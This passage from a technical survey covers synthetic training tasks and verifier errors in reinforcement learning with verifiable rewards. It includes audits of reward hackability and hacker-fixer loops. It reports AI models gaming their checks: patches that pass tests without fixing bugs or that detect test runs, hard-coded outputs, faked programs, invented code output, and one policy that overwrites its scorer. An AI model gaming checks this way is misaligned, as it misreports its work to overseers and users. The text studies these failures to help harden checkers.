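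An extension of the method to other languages provides a better control. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, wanted to improve models in languages that have little specialist text. They made gap questions from English documents and translated them. They also made mixed versions, either by pairing a passage in one language with options in the other or by switching languages within the passage. All the models they compared trained on the same general reasoning tasks, and all but one also trained on some version of the security questions. These are the results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on translated security benchmarks:

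| Security questions used in training | Korean | Swahili | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| English | 54.6 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| Translated | 58.5 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| English and translated, kept separate | 55.8 | 41.3 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| English, translated and mixed | 61.5 | 42.8 | 61.5 | 61.8 |

The English questions alone helped considerably in Korean and Hindi but hardly at all in Swahili and Japanese. Adding mixed questions gave the best score in every language, 0.8 to 3.0 points above the next best version. On Korean medical questions, the lead was 0.8 points for one model and 0.5 for another, so the advantage seems consistent but is often small.

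### The right option for the wrong reason

*Golden Goose* shows four of the options for the ammonia question, and a policy could pick the right one without knowing any chemistry. It could rule out two wrong equations because they have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on each side. An even easier clue is in the explanation, which says before the gap that ammonia generates OH⁻. Only one of the four equations produces OH⁻.

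When Lu and colleagues offered only three options, the small model mostly looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, this takes longer, and the limit on the length of the policy's answer makes it less effective. But adding options helps less if the distractors are weak. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the chance of picking the right option after flawed reasoning as

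(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options and *λ* is the share of cases in which the policy guesses at random. In the other cases, it finds the right option with probability *s*, for instance by ruling out implausible ones. If *λ* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, the policy picks the right option out of nine 26% of the time. Doubling the number of options reduces this to 23%, while keeping nine options but using distractors good enough to halve *s* reduces it to 16%.

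Guo and colleagues also found that flawed reasoning led to the right option in 24.1% of responses when there were two options and 9.5% when there were ten. In a separate test on medical questions, stronger distractors reduced this share from 26.0% to 11.0%. Their method finds strong distractors by generating new ones, measuring how often the model chooses each, and replacing the weakest over seven rounds.

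This search can produce a distractor that is also correct. For example, a question's options could include both "vitamin B1" and "thiamine", which are the same substance. The generator made this kind of mistake at least once for 222 of 5,000 questions. Guo and colleagues' method detects and replaces such duplicates. Golden Goose prompts GPT-5 to write incorrect options, but Lu and colleagues describe no check that the options are incorrect, so some correct choices may receive no reward.

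The distractors can also differ from the right answer in style. In the forum and textbook questions, GPT-5 writes the distractors, but the right answer is text removed from the source, so a policy might learn to tell them apart by style alone. Lu and colleagues don't report testing for this, which could be done by showing a model the nine options without the passage. If the model picked the right answer much more often than the 11% expected by chance, the options would contain clues to it.

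Picking an answer is also easier than producing one. The improvement in mathematics and coding is reassuring, because the model has to write its own answer or program on those benchmarks. But Lu and colleagues kept the old tasks in the training mixture, so the model continued to practise writing answers. Park and colleagues also mixed in other tasks, to keep their models from adapting too closely to the multiple-choice format, and found that this made training more stable. Guo and colleagues found that models did best on tests with the same number of options as their training questions, which suggests that they had partly learned the format. So far, the evidence supports adding multiple-choice questions to tasks with written answers, but not replacing those tasks.

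### Why not ask for the missing text?

Lu and colleagues give two reasons against having the policy write the missing step in its own words and a judge compare it with the original. A capable judge takes a lot of compute to run during training, and heavily trained reasoning models tend to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem. When ProRL-1.5B-v2 had to write the missing text for the mathematics tasks, it failed every attempt on over 83% of them.

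The second reason partly reflects the habits of one small model. When it solved the whole problem correctly instead of giving the requested step, that counted as a failure, so the 83% doesn't show how many problems were too hard. A model that follows instructions better might manage the open version, but that version would still need a judge, which adds cost and can make mistakes.

Guo and colleagues give another reason for keeping the options in existing exam questions. Experts wrote the wrong options to match common misconceptions, and removing them discards that work. When Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions, its average score over five medical benchmarks was 40.9% with the original options, 40.8% without options and 42.6% with improved wrong options. The corresponding scores for a Llama model were 49.5%, 50.5% and 51.9%. Four of the five benchmarks were multiple-choice,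 which favours training in that format. On the fifth, the Llama model did slightly better after training without options.

### Extracting short answers

If a text already contains a short answer, a pipeline can extract it and doesn't need distractors. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 5 million items from educational websites and forums, then returned to the original pages and kept questions with a clear human-written answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro selected about 1 million whose answers were short enough to check. A second Gemini model attempted each of these eight times, and Ma and colleagues dropped the questions it always or never got right, which left about 230,000 on subjects from physics to finance.

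Even short answers are hard to compare. In one example, a standard rule-based checker rejected the policy's answer of "4.9 N·m" because the expected answer was "4.9 J", although the two are the same amount of energy. Ma and colleagues collected 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, and the rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them. They therefore trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter language model to compare answers, and it accepted 78.7%. This test measures only false negatives, since a checker that accepted everything would score 100%.

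The reward in *General-Reasoner* therefore depends on a language model, which only has to compare two short answers. Such models can be fairly accurate. In one setting that *VerifyBench* (2025) tested, the best one was right about 96% of the time in chemistry and 90% in biology. *General-Reasoner* also reduces the reward if the policy's answer is much longer or shorter than the expected one. This discourages long answers, and it should also make the policy less likely to list several possible answers so that the checker might accept one.

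Training on these questions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Training on only the mathematics questions raised it to 56.9%, so most of the gain didn't require the other subjects. The other subjects mattered more on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, where the model scored 34.2% after training on the full set and 29.8% after training on mathematics alone. The checker made less difference than the error rates might suggest. After 120 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the small language model as its checker and 58.1% with the rules.

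In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also convert documents into questions with answers, producing 1.2 million across more than nine subject areas. They report that reinforcement learning on these questions matched the results of continued training on ordinary text with as little as a hundredth of the tokens. The reduction in compute could be smaller, because the policy has to write several attempts at each question.

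### Questions that need several searches

A question with a short answer can also require a long search. Suppose one web page names the engineer of a little-known bridge, another gives her birthplace, and a third gives the year that town's railway station opened. A model can combine these facts into the question "When did the station open in the town where the bridge's engineer was born?" The policy has to find all three pages to answer it, but the checker only has to compare the policy's answer with the correct year.

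DeepSeek created questions for V3.2's search agent in a similar way. One agent started from an obscure person, place or thing, explored it with a search tool, and combined what it found into a question and an answer. Other agents then tried to answer the question, and a separate agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong.

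This filter guarantees difficult questions, but it can also favour questions with wrong answers. If the original answer is wrong and the checking agent fails to notice, agents that answer correctly are marked wrong. The question then looks both valid and difficult, so the pipeline keeps it.

### Predicting the next words

The most direct method is to have the policy predict the text itself, without a separate question. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement pre-training, in which the policy reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next and predicts the next token. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise, so in principle any word in any text could serve as a task.

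Many tokens are too easy to be worth eight rollouts of reasoning, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find tokens that were hard to predict, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on those tokens. Before training, the larger model predicted 20.4% of the most uncertain tokens correctly without reasoning and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly with reasoning. Its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA. After a further short period of ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 58.3% on 200 test questions, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning.

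The training text was a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on ordinary web text. The next step in a mathematical solution often follows from the previous ones, while the next word of a news article may depend on a fact that the policy can't work out. Exact matching also rejects good alternatives. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the word after "Electric force grows with charge" is "size". A policy that predicted "magnitude" would get no reward, although the sentence would mean the same.

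*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for predicting the next segment of a text instead of the next token. A longer segment gives more scope for reasoning, but the prediction is much less likely to match it word for word. The reward therefore has to allow for different wording, which brings back the problem of deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

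### Errors in the source

All these methods treat the source as correct, but forum solutions are sometimes incomplete, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and textbooks contain mistakes. If the removed line is wrong, the checker rewards the policy for choosing the mistake. The programming problems may be especially risky, because *rStar-Coder* could not establish the right outputs for most of its invented problems when the solutions disagreed too much. If Golden Goose uses those problems, some of its "correct" lines come from solutions that don't work.

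Ma and colleagues' filter should catch many such errors, because a capable model will rarely agree with a wrong answer in any of eight attempts. But it also drops sound questions that are too hard for that model. Park and colleagues add a program that reliably checks whether the removed text appears word for word in the passage. This prevents GPT-style paraphrasing from changing the answer, though the passage itself can still be wrong.

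Even when the source text is correct, converting it into a question can remove the most valuable part of the task. A mathematician proving a theorem has to find the line of argument, but a policy that picks one missing step receives the rest of the proof. The ammonia question originally asked for an explanation of the reactions, and the converted version already contains most of that explanation.

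## How often are generated checkers wrong?

A question taken from a textbook needs only a simple comparison of answers, but most other tasks need a checker of their own. Studies of how often such checkers are wrong deal with four different situations:

- People wrote the tests for a real bug, as in SWE-bench.
- People wrote the tests, but a model or a program planted the bug, as in SWE-smith.
- A model wrote the tests.
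- A model wrote a check on the state of an application, such as the query on the shop's database.

Most of the measurements are of tests that people wrote. Their results provide a baseline for generated checkers, but errors in SWE-bench's tests are not evidence that language models write bad tests.

The results also depend on what a study counts. For example, the shop's query passes the gate but does not detect the cancellation of order 18. Suppose a policy attempts the task 100 times. It succeeds 60 times, fails 36 times in ways that the query detects, and wrongly cancels order 18 the other 4 times. The query accepts 4 of the 40 wrong results, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Of the 64 accepted results, 4 are wrong, so about 6% of the rewards are undeserved. An audit that instead counts the tasks on which any wrong result can pass would classify this task as hackable, and would report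 a rate of 100% for a collection of such tasks.

### Tests that people wrote

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems from the benchmark. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular detail of the original fix, such as a function name that wasn't in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things not described in the issue. For example, one issue described only one of three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

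OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. These flaws remained even though three engineers had reviewed each problem when OpenAI put the benchmark together.

OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of all public tasks according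 to the engineers and 4.1% according to the other review. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests were too strict, or the issue left out or misstated a requirement.

Such reviews are better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. When a test rejects correct patches, good models fail and people notice, but a test that accepts wrong patches only raises the score. Finding lenient tests requires looking for wrong patches that pass.

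### What an attacker can get past the tests

Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. For each task, a language model acting as the attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. The paper's November 2026 version tests its main claims by running code.

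A program compared each passing patch with the reference to exclude copies. Another model then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the audit compared the results with those of the reference. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result.

Claude Sonnet 4 got patches through on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only reproduced the correct fix. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. An earlier version of the audit counted all 14, and Gupta and Joshi still quote a rate of 28.5%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more (its figures are averages over three runs):

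| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. More attempts also raise the rate. Across its three runs with part of the reference, Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch for 35 of the 49 tasks (71%). A policy in training normally can't see the reference, but it makes many more attempts and learns from the rewards, so what it would find can't be predicted from any of the rows.

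Without the reference, the attacker also produced the correct fix by accident in 28 of its 91 passing patches. Some fixes are so short that they are the easiest way to pass the tests, although Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorized them from its training data.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. One issue in the audit asked for a change in how a function handles an empty list. The reference applied the change to every kind of empty collection, while the attacker's patch applied it only to lists. Both do what the issue asked. The last column of the table is therefore stricter and counts only differences on cases that the issue describes.

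This stricter measure can miss real hacks. Some patches worked only for the exact values in the tests, or applied the fix only when they detected that a test was running. The script's inputs may not expose such a patch on a case from the issue. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), twice as many as the stricter measure found.

Models pass hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the success rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in one run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had produced a patch that passed the tests, whether or not the patch was correct. So most of the gap seems to reflect how easy the tasks are to pass. After combining three runs of Sonnet 5.5, Rajan found modest evidence that weak tests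 also contribute.

Careful human repair doesn't remove all the loopholes. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes for each. Sonnet 5.5 then tried to hack 100 tasks from the repaired version, once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. It succeeded on 23. It also hacked 9 of 112 tasks on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks.

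Models trying to solve the task exploit such loopholes much less often. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a minimum, because a patch counted only if its behaviour differed on a stated requirement and it was judged wrong in all three model reviews.

### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

For training, the most relevant number is the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong. Rajan took 873 rewarded patches from SWE-smith's training data, one per task, and compared each with the reference for its task. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue described.

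A language model then reviewed the patches in this last group. It judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged most of the others to be harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output differed. A different model, which hadn't seen these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models called wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person labelled any of the cases.

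Some of the wrong patches handled only the tested case, and one dropped security checks. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The model that wrote the issue had described something slightly different from the code the tests checked.

The same method found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches from R2E-Gym (5.4%). A model wrote some of R2E-Gym's tests, but the audit doesn't separate them from the human-written ones, so the result doesn't show whether model-written tests let more wrong fixes through. Both rates leave out patches identical to the reference (7% of those extracted from SWE-smith and 14% from R2E-Gym), so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded patches is slightly lower.

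Open-SWE-Traces, a collection from NVIDIA, contains rollouts on the real bugs of SWE-rebench V2. Rajan found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded patches, or 2.3%. For two of these, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a policy could ignore the issue and still get the full reward. The rate may be lower because real bugs come with better tests than artificial ones, or because Rajan used a stricter review for this collection. Counting the doubtful cases that nobody reviewed would raise the rate to as much as 4.4%.

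The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym rates come from imitation learning data. They could be higher in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn which wrong fixes pass.

### Tests that a model wrote

Rajan had Sonnet 4 repair the weak tests in SWE-bench Verified by writing new ones meant to reject the attacker's patches. Of the 105 new tests that ran properly, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Typical mistakes were importing from the wrong path and testing for the opposite of what the documentation says.

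The gate removes all of these tests, so the 61.9% shows how much of the model's work a pipeline has to throw away. It is weak evidence about the tests that remain, and it also comes from an older model and only 11 tasks.

To find out how good the remaining tests are, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran model-written tests on a large number of other patches. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 programming tasks, an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong ones per task, all written by coding agents. Twelve agents then each wrote a test suite for every task. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

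| Test writer | Suites that pass the gate | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Suites that pass the gate and judge every patch correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |

The last column sets a very high standard. If a suite had a 98% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, it would still get all 133 or so right only 7% of the time. The best score, 9.21%, therefore doesn't mean the other suites are useless.

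The table shows that passing the gate guarantees little. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites passed the gate on 59.3% of the tasks but judged every patch correctly on only 9.2%, so about five in six of the suites that passed got at least one patch wrong. The suites that passed also rejected at least 15% of correct patches on average, and those patches would get no reward. This is because the suites accepted 50.2% of correct patches overall, so even if those that failed the gate accepted none, those that passed accepted only about 85%.

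Most errors in the table are false negatives, as in OpenAI's reviews of human-written tests. But the tasks were unusually hard, because Lu, Wang and colleagues removed tasks where the models they tried passed the gate consistently. The benchmark's own tests also determined which patches counted as correct.

One task involves Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its configuration listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. The generated tests passed the gate, then rejected 66% of the wrong patches and accepted 49% of the correct ones. But the issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so at least some of the disagreement may be the fault of the official tests.

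### Checks on an application's state

There seems to be no comparable audit of the checks that models write on the state of a shop, a bank or a booking system. The reviews of Agent World Model counted bugs in the applications, not wrong verdicts by the checking functions. The closest measurement is from Chae and colleagues' small study of recreated websites, where four students found the right verdict in 76% of 30 cases.

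Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which 13 leading models exploited script-based checkers at rates between 0% and 22.3%. These rates depend on the models as much as on the checkers, and they don't count correct solutions that the checkers rejected.

Command-line tasks offer better evidence about a similar kind of check. Their checkers usually examine what the policy leaves behind, such as files, installed programs and command output. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 such tasks from five collections. The attackers saw only the instruction and the working environment, as a policy normally would. A judge then read each passing rollout to separate hacks from real solutions.

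The attackers hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark, they hacked 13 of 89. The researchers manually checked 49 of the hackable environments and agreed with the judge on all of them. The common hacks were reading an answer from an unprotected file, hard-coding the expected output, and substituting a fake for a program that the checker relies on.

Zhong and colleagues describe most such checkers as hand-written, so the 16% isn't an error rate for generated ones. The figure is also hard to apply to a shop, where the policy usually has only a few tools and can't replace programs. A checker that queries the shop's database is probably safer from tampering, but it can still miss side effects.

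### Repairing a checker before training

A repair can replace one error with another, as with the expense spreadsheet. To fix the shop's query, a model could require that no other order has changed and that the refunds for order 17 add up to $40. The query would then reject the cancellation of order 18 and accept a refund in two payments. But if the model instead required the rest of the database to stay the same, the query would also reject a policy that sent the customer a confirmation, because the message adds a row to another table.

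**Running the new test.** The simplest safeguard is to run each new test on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the known wrong patch, which must fail. Many pipelines run the test only on the reference solution and rely on a judge to decide whether it would block the wrong patch. In Rajan's experiments, a judge said that 92 new tests would each block a particular wrong patch. Running the tests could settle 61 of these cases, and the judge was right in 31 of them. The judge also reported that the tests for 7 of 8 hackable tasks now blocked every known hack, but this was true of only one task.

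Running both halves works much better. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data, and the pipeline produced a working test for 290 of them. It also produced one for each of the 9 wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces. The scripts that compared SWE-smith's patches with the reference cost about 5 cents per patch, roughly as much as making the task.

A test that meets both conditions can still be too strict, because it has been shown to accept only one correct solution. When Rajan ran the new DeepSWE tests on 437 patches that had passed the old ones, the new tests rejected 31. Twelve were the known wrong fixes, but nobody has reviewed the other 19, so it isn't clear whether the tests caught more wrong fixes or rejected good ones.

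A larger set of correct and wrong patches can also help train better test writers. Lu, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing examples of test writing to train a Qwen model. When they chose examples whose tests passed the gate, the trained model's tests accepted 44.0% of correct patches and rejected 59.0% of wrong ones. When they chose the same amount of data by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones, the trained model's tests accepted 50.3% of correct patches and rejected 64.4% of wrong ones.

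**Fuzzing.** A developer can also test a checker on large numbers of deliberately altered answers, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran such answers through a faulty checker and a stricter one, and used the disagreements to decide what to repair. One experiment used 500 wrong tool calls, for example with the wrong tool or the wrong date. The faulty checker tested only whether the required fields were present. Each row of the table adds one check to those above it:

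| Check | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| Nothing surrounds the call | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors. The initial rate of 87% doesn't show how often real checkers fail, because Ray put the bugs in on purpose. The final rate of zero is unsurprising, since the altered calls contain the same kinds of mistake that the repairs fix.

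A low error rate in such a test can be misleading. Ray also ran 80 wrong tool calls through an existing format checker, which accepted none. But the checker couldn't read any of them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same form.

Fuzzing can also reveal false negatives if the alterations preserve the meaning. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms, for instance by adding a full stop or a line break. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. One also accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, because its error tolerance grows with the size of the number. These are existing programs that compare answers, so even simple, widely used checkers need this kind of test.

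Testing checkers on altered answers can expose problems that an attacker misses. Rajan damaged the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, such as by scaling the numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong results, though Sonnet 5.5's attacks had not got past any of them. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

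Zhong and colleagues automated the search for loopholes with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker, which can read the checker's code, tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the checker to reject that hack. The solver then attempts the task as intended, and the change is kept only if the new checker accepts the solver's result. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row. Tasks that use the same scoring code can share repairs.

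On KernelBench, where the policy writes fast programs for graphics processors, the loop seemed to work perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked the original checker in 76% of attempts but never hacked the repaired one, even though a weaker Gemini model had made the repairs. The success rate of attacks based on published hacks also fell from 62% to zero.

But the repaired checker also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution didn't use a standard function that many others need, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that function. After they showed the fixer some rejected solutions and had it relax the rules, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still blocked all the attacks.

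With a real solver on 77 command-line tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, while that of attacks based on published hacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some of the newly rejected attempts may have been wrong, but others were apparently good. On one task, the fixer required the policy's calculations to match the reference, which blocked a hack but also rejected solutions using a legitimate variation of the method.

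*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later version of the loop that keeps the checker separate from the environment where the policy works. The hacker can read the checker but can't edit it, and a judge prevents the fixer from treating honest solutions as hacks. Rajan reports that this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

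Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the checker. One command-line task requires the policy to make a file unrecoverable by overwriting it several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so a checker that examines only the final state can't tell whether the policy overwrote the file first.

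## What does a faulty checker do to the model trained on it?

Audits and repairs leave some errors in a checker, so a policy usually trains on some wrong rewards. The harm depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause these errors. The errors mostly just slow learning if it can't, but otherwise training may teach the policy to cause them instead of doing the task.

### When the errors are random

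Suppose a checker makes its mistakes by chance, with a false-positive rate of *p* and a false-negative rate of *n*, whatever the rollout contains. A correct rollout then earns 1 − *n* on average, and a wrong one earns *p*. Training depends on the difference between them:

*J* = 1 − *p* − *n*

If a checker passes wrong rollouts with probability *p* = 0.1 and rejects correct ones with probability *n* = 0.2, correct rollouts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, *J*, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. For a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time, the mean reward is 0.275. Correct rollouts are on average 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it, whereas with a perfect checker they would be 0.75 above and 0.25 below. The errors reduce the strength of learning to 70% of what a perfect checker would give, but don't change its direction.

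GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the checker's errors change. In a large group, this lowers the signal here only slightly, from 70% to 68% of its normal strength, but the drop is larger on hard tasks. If the policy succeeds only 2% of the time, most rewards are false positives, and the signal falls to about 31%.

If *J* is 0, correct and wrong rollouts receive the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. This happens, for example, when a checker accepts 40% of all rollouts at random. If *J* is below 0, wrong rollouts receive a higher average reward than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

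Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe how this develops over time. Let *w* be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

rate of change of *w* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

While the policy gives some right and some wrong answers, every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether the policy ends up giving only right answers or only wrong ones. In this model, training with any *J* above 0 eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker. But a policy that never answers correctly stays at *w* = 1, however good the checker is.

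The result assumes unlimited training and error rates that depend only on whether an answer is correct. It also ignores common safeguards that keep a policy close to its starting point. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors, its accuracy rose if *J* was above 0 and fell if *J* was below 0. However, Gupta and Joshi report that at a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Two checkers with the same *J* can therefore give different results.

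Some models tolerate much more noise than others. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that error rate (*J* = 0.4).

### When the policy can learn the error

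The formula fails if a policy can repeat whatever made the checker accept a bad rollout. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts in the shop, one properly cancels and refunds order 17, another edits the database so that the order only looks cancelled and refunded, and the other six fail. The checker accepts the first two and rejects the six failures, which each get an advantage of −0.58. Both accepted rollouts get +1.73, so training encourages the exploit as much as the real success.

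At this point the checker accepts one of seven wrong rollouts, so *J* is 0.86, and the formula predicts that wrong rollouts will disappear. But only the six plain failures become rarer. Suppose the policy ends up completing the task properly half the time and editing the database the other half. The checker then accepts every rollout, right or wrong, so *J* falls to 0, every advantage is zero, and learning stops with half the results wrong. The wrong share could end up even higher, because the same edit may work on many tasks, while a proper refund takes different steps each time.

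*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some feature of the answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

To compare these errors, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program always knows the right answer. They added one chosen error at a time to a perfect checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The table shows how often each model then gave the right answer to 500 new questions, in percent:

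| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

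Random errors did little harm to Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did less harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

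The systematic false positives were much more damaging. When the checker accepted approximate answers, after about 50 steps nearly every rollout earned a reward and improvement stopped. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound calculations. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

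Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. If it is positive, the trigger tends to accompany good answers, and rewarding it usually leads to a plateau. If it is negative, the result depends on how often the trigger appears before training. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word trigger. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the original model's answers and the second in 5.9%. The model trained with "reason step by" ended with 2% of its answers correct because it repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. The model trained with "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and got 89% right.

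A checker that makes fewer errors before training can still produce a worse model. Checkers that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer errors at first than a checker that accepted both, but the models trained on them were worse. The one-sided errors apparently pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating. The effect of a faulty checker also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that loophole had no effect on it. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same main patterns as the smaller models.

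These loopholes were artificial, but policies have also found natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the policy had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule labeled each example correctly. Policies learned to list the labels instead of inferring a rule, and after about 250 steps the reward kept rising while real performance stalled. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

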